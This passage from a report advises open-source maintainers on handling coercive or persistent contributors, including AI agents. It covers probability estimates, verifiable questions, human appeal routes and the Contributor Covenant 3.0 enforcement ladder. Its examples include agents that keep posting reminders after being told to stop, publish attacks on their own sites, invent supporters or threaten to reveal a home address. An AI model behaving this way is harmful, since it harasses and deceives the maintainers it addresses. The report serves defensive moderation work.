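| Block the account | On paper, but an honest person may not return | Very little, unless a new account appears with the same request |

The first two change p the most. Suppose the maintainer thinks there is a 15% chance that a thread is coercive and asks what has changed since the refusal. If 80% of honest contributors would give a useful answer but only 20% of coercive ones would, a useful answer lowers the chance of coercion to about 4%, and an empty one raises it to about 41%. Under the earlier assumptions about the harm of a wrong decision, 41% is more than enough to justify locking the thread but too low to justify a block.

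Since a model can write a plausible answer to almost anything, the question should call for something the maintainer can check. One bot in the slop study asked authors to attach a screenshot or recording if they were human and had tested their change. Another closed pull requests but invited authors to resubmit if the bot had made a mistake. This invitation is generous, but an agent may treat it as permission to keep resubmitting.

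Anyone who gets an automatic response needs a way to reach a person. The bug-reporting company HackerOne uses agents to handle close to half of its reports, mostly clear cases such as spam and duplicates. According to HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave*, a researcher who comments on an automatically closed report gets a human review, so one follow-up is enough to correct a false positive. Researchers reporting bugs to Apple could request a higher quota, which would have served the same purpose had Bynario received one in time. A project that slows an account should leave a separate route for urgent security reports.

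Communities have had formal ladders of this kind for years. The Contributor Covenant is a code of conduct that thousands of open-source projects have adopted, Linux among them. Version 3.0, which the Organization for Ethical Source (2025) released in July 2025, recast its enforcement section as "Addressing and Repairing Harm" and made it an aim to bring people back safely after an incident. The section has four steps:

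1. A private written warning, after which the person might apologise or ask what the project expects of them.
2. Temporarily limited activities, with a cooling-off period that may cover only certain channels or people.
3. Temporary suspension, with conditions for returning.
4. A permanent ban, for repeated violations that nothing else has stopped or for one so serious that the community can't otherwise be safe.

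Moderators may skip steps when a violation is severe. This fits the threshold, because a threat to publish someone's home address leaves little doubt about p and makes M very large. For less serious matters, Ubuntu's *Code of Conduct Enforcement Process* describes a talk and an informal warning as the most common approach and reserves bans for rare cases.

The Covenant covers much of the conduct this report discusses. Its definition of harassment includes "unnecessary personal attention after any clear request to stop" and crossing boundaries that someone has explicitly stated. An agent that posts twenty more reminders after the maintainer asks it to stop has crossed such a boundary, whatever its motive. The Covenant fits other cases less well. It applies in community spaces and when someone officially represents the community, so it may not cover an attack that the agent posts on its own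 website, though it would cover linking to the attack from the project's thread. It bans impersonating someone else but doesn't clearly ban inventing a supporter.

The ladder was also written for people. A cooling-off period gives a person time to reflect, but an agent that runs on a schedule will resume afterward with the same instructions. For an agent, the useful part of a suspension is the list of conditions for returning, such as a corrected instruction file. The warning should go to the operator, who can meet those conditions. If nobody knows who the operator is, the maintainer can post the conditions in the thread before locking it.

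A permanent ban is more likely to keep out an honest newcomer, who will usually take it as final, than a determined operator, who can open another account in a minute. It is still the right response to an account that keeps making threats, because an operator who starts a new account at least loses the old one's history. For a contributor who may only be stubborn, locking the thread and giving an address for appeals will stop most of the messages, and the maintainer can reverse both steps the next morning.
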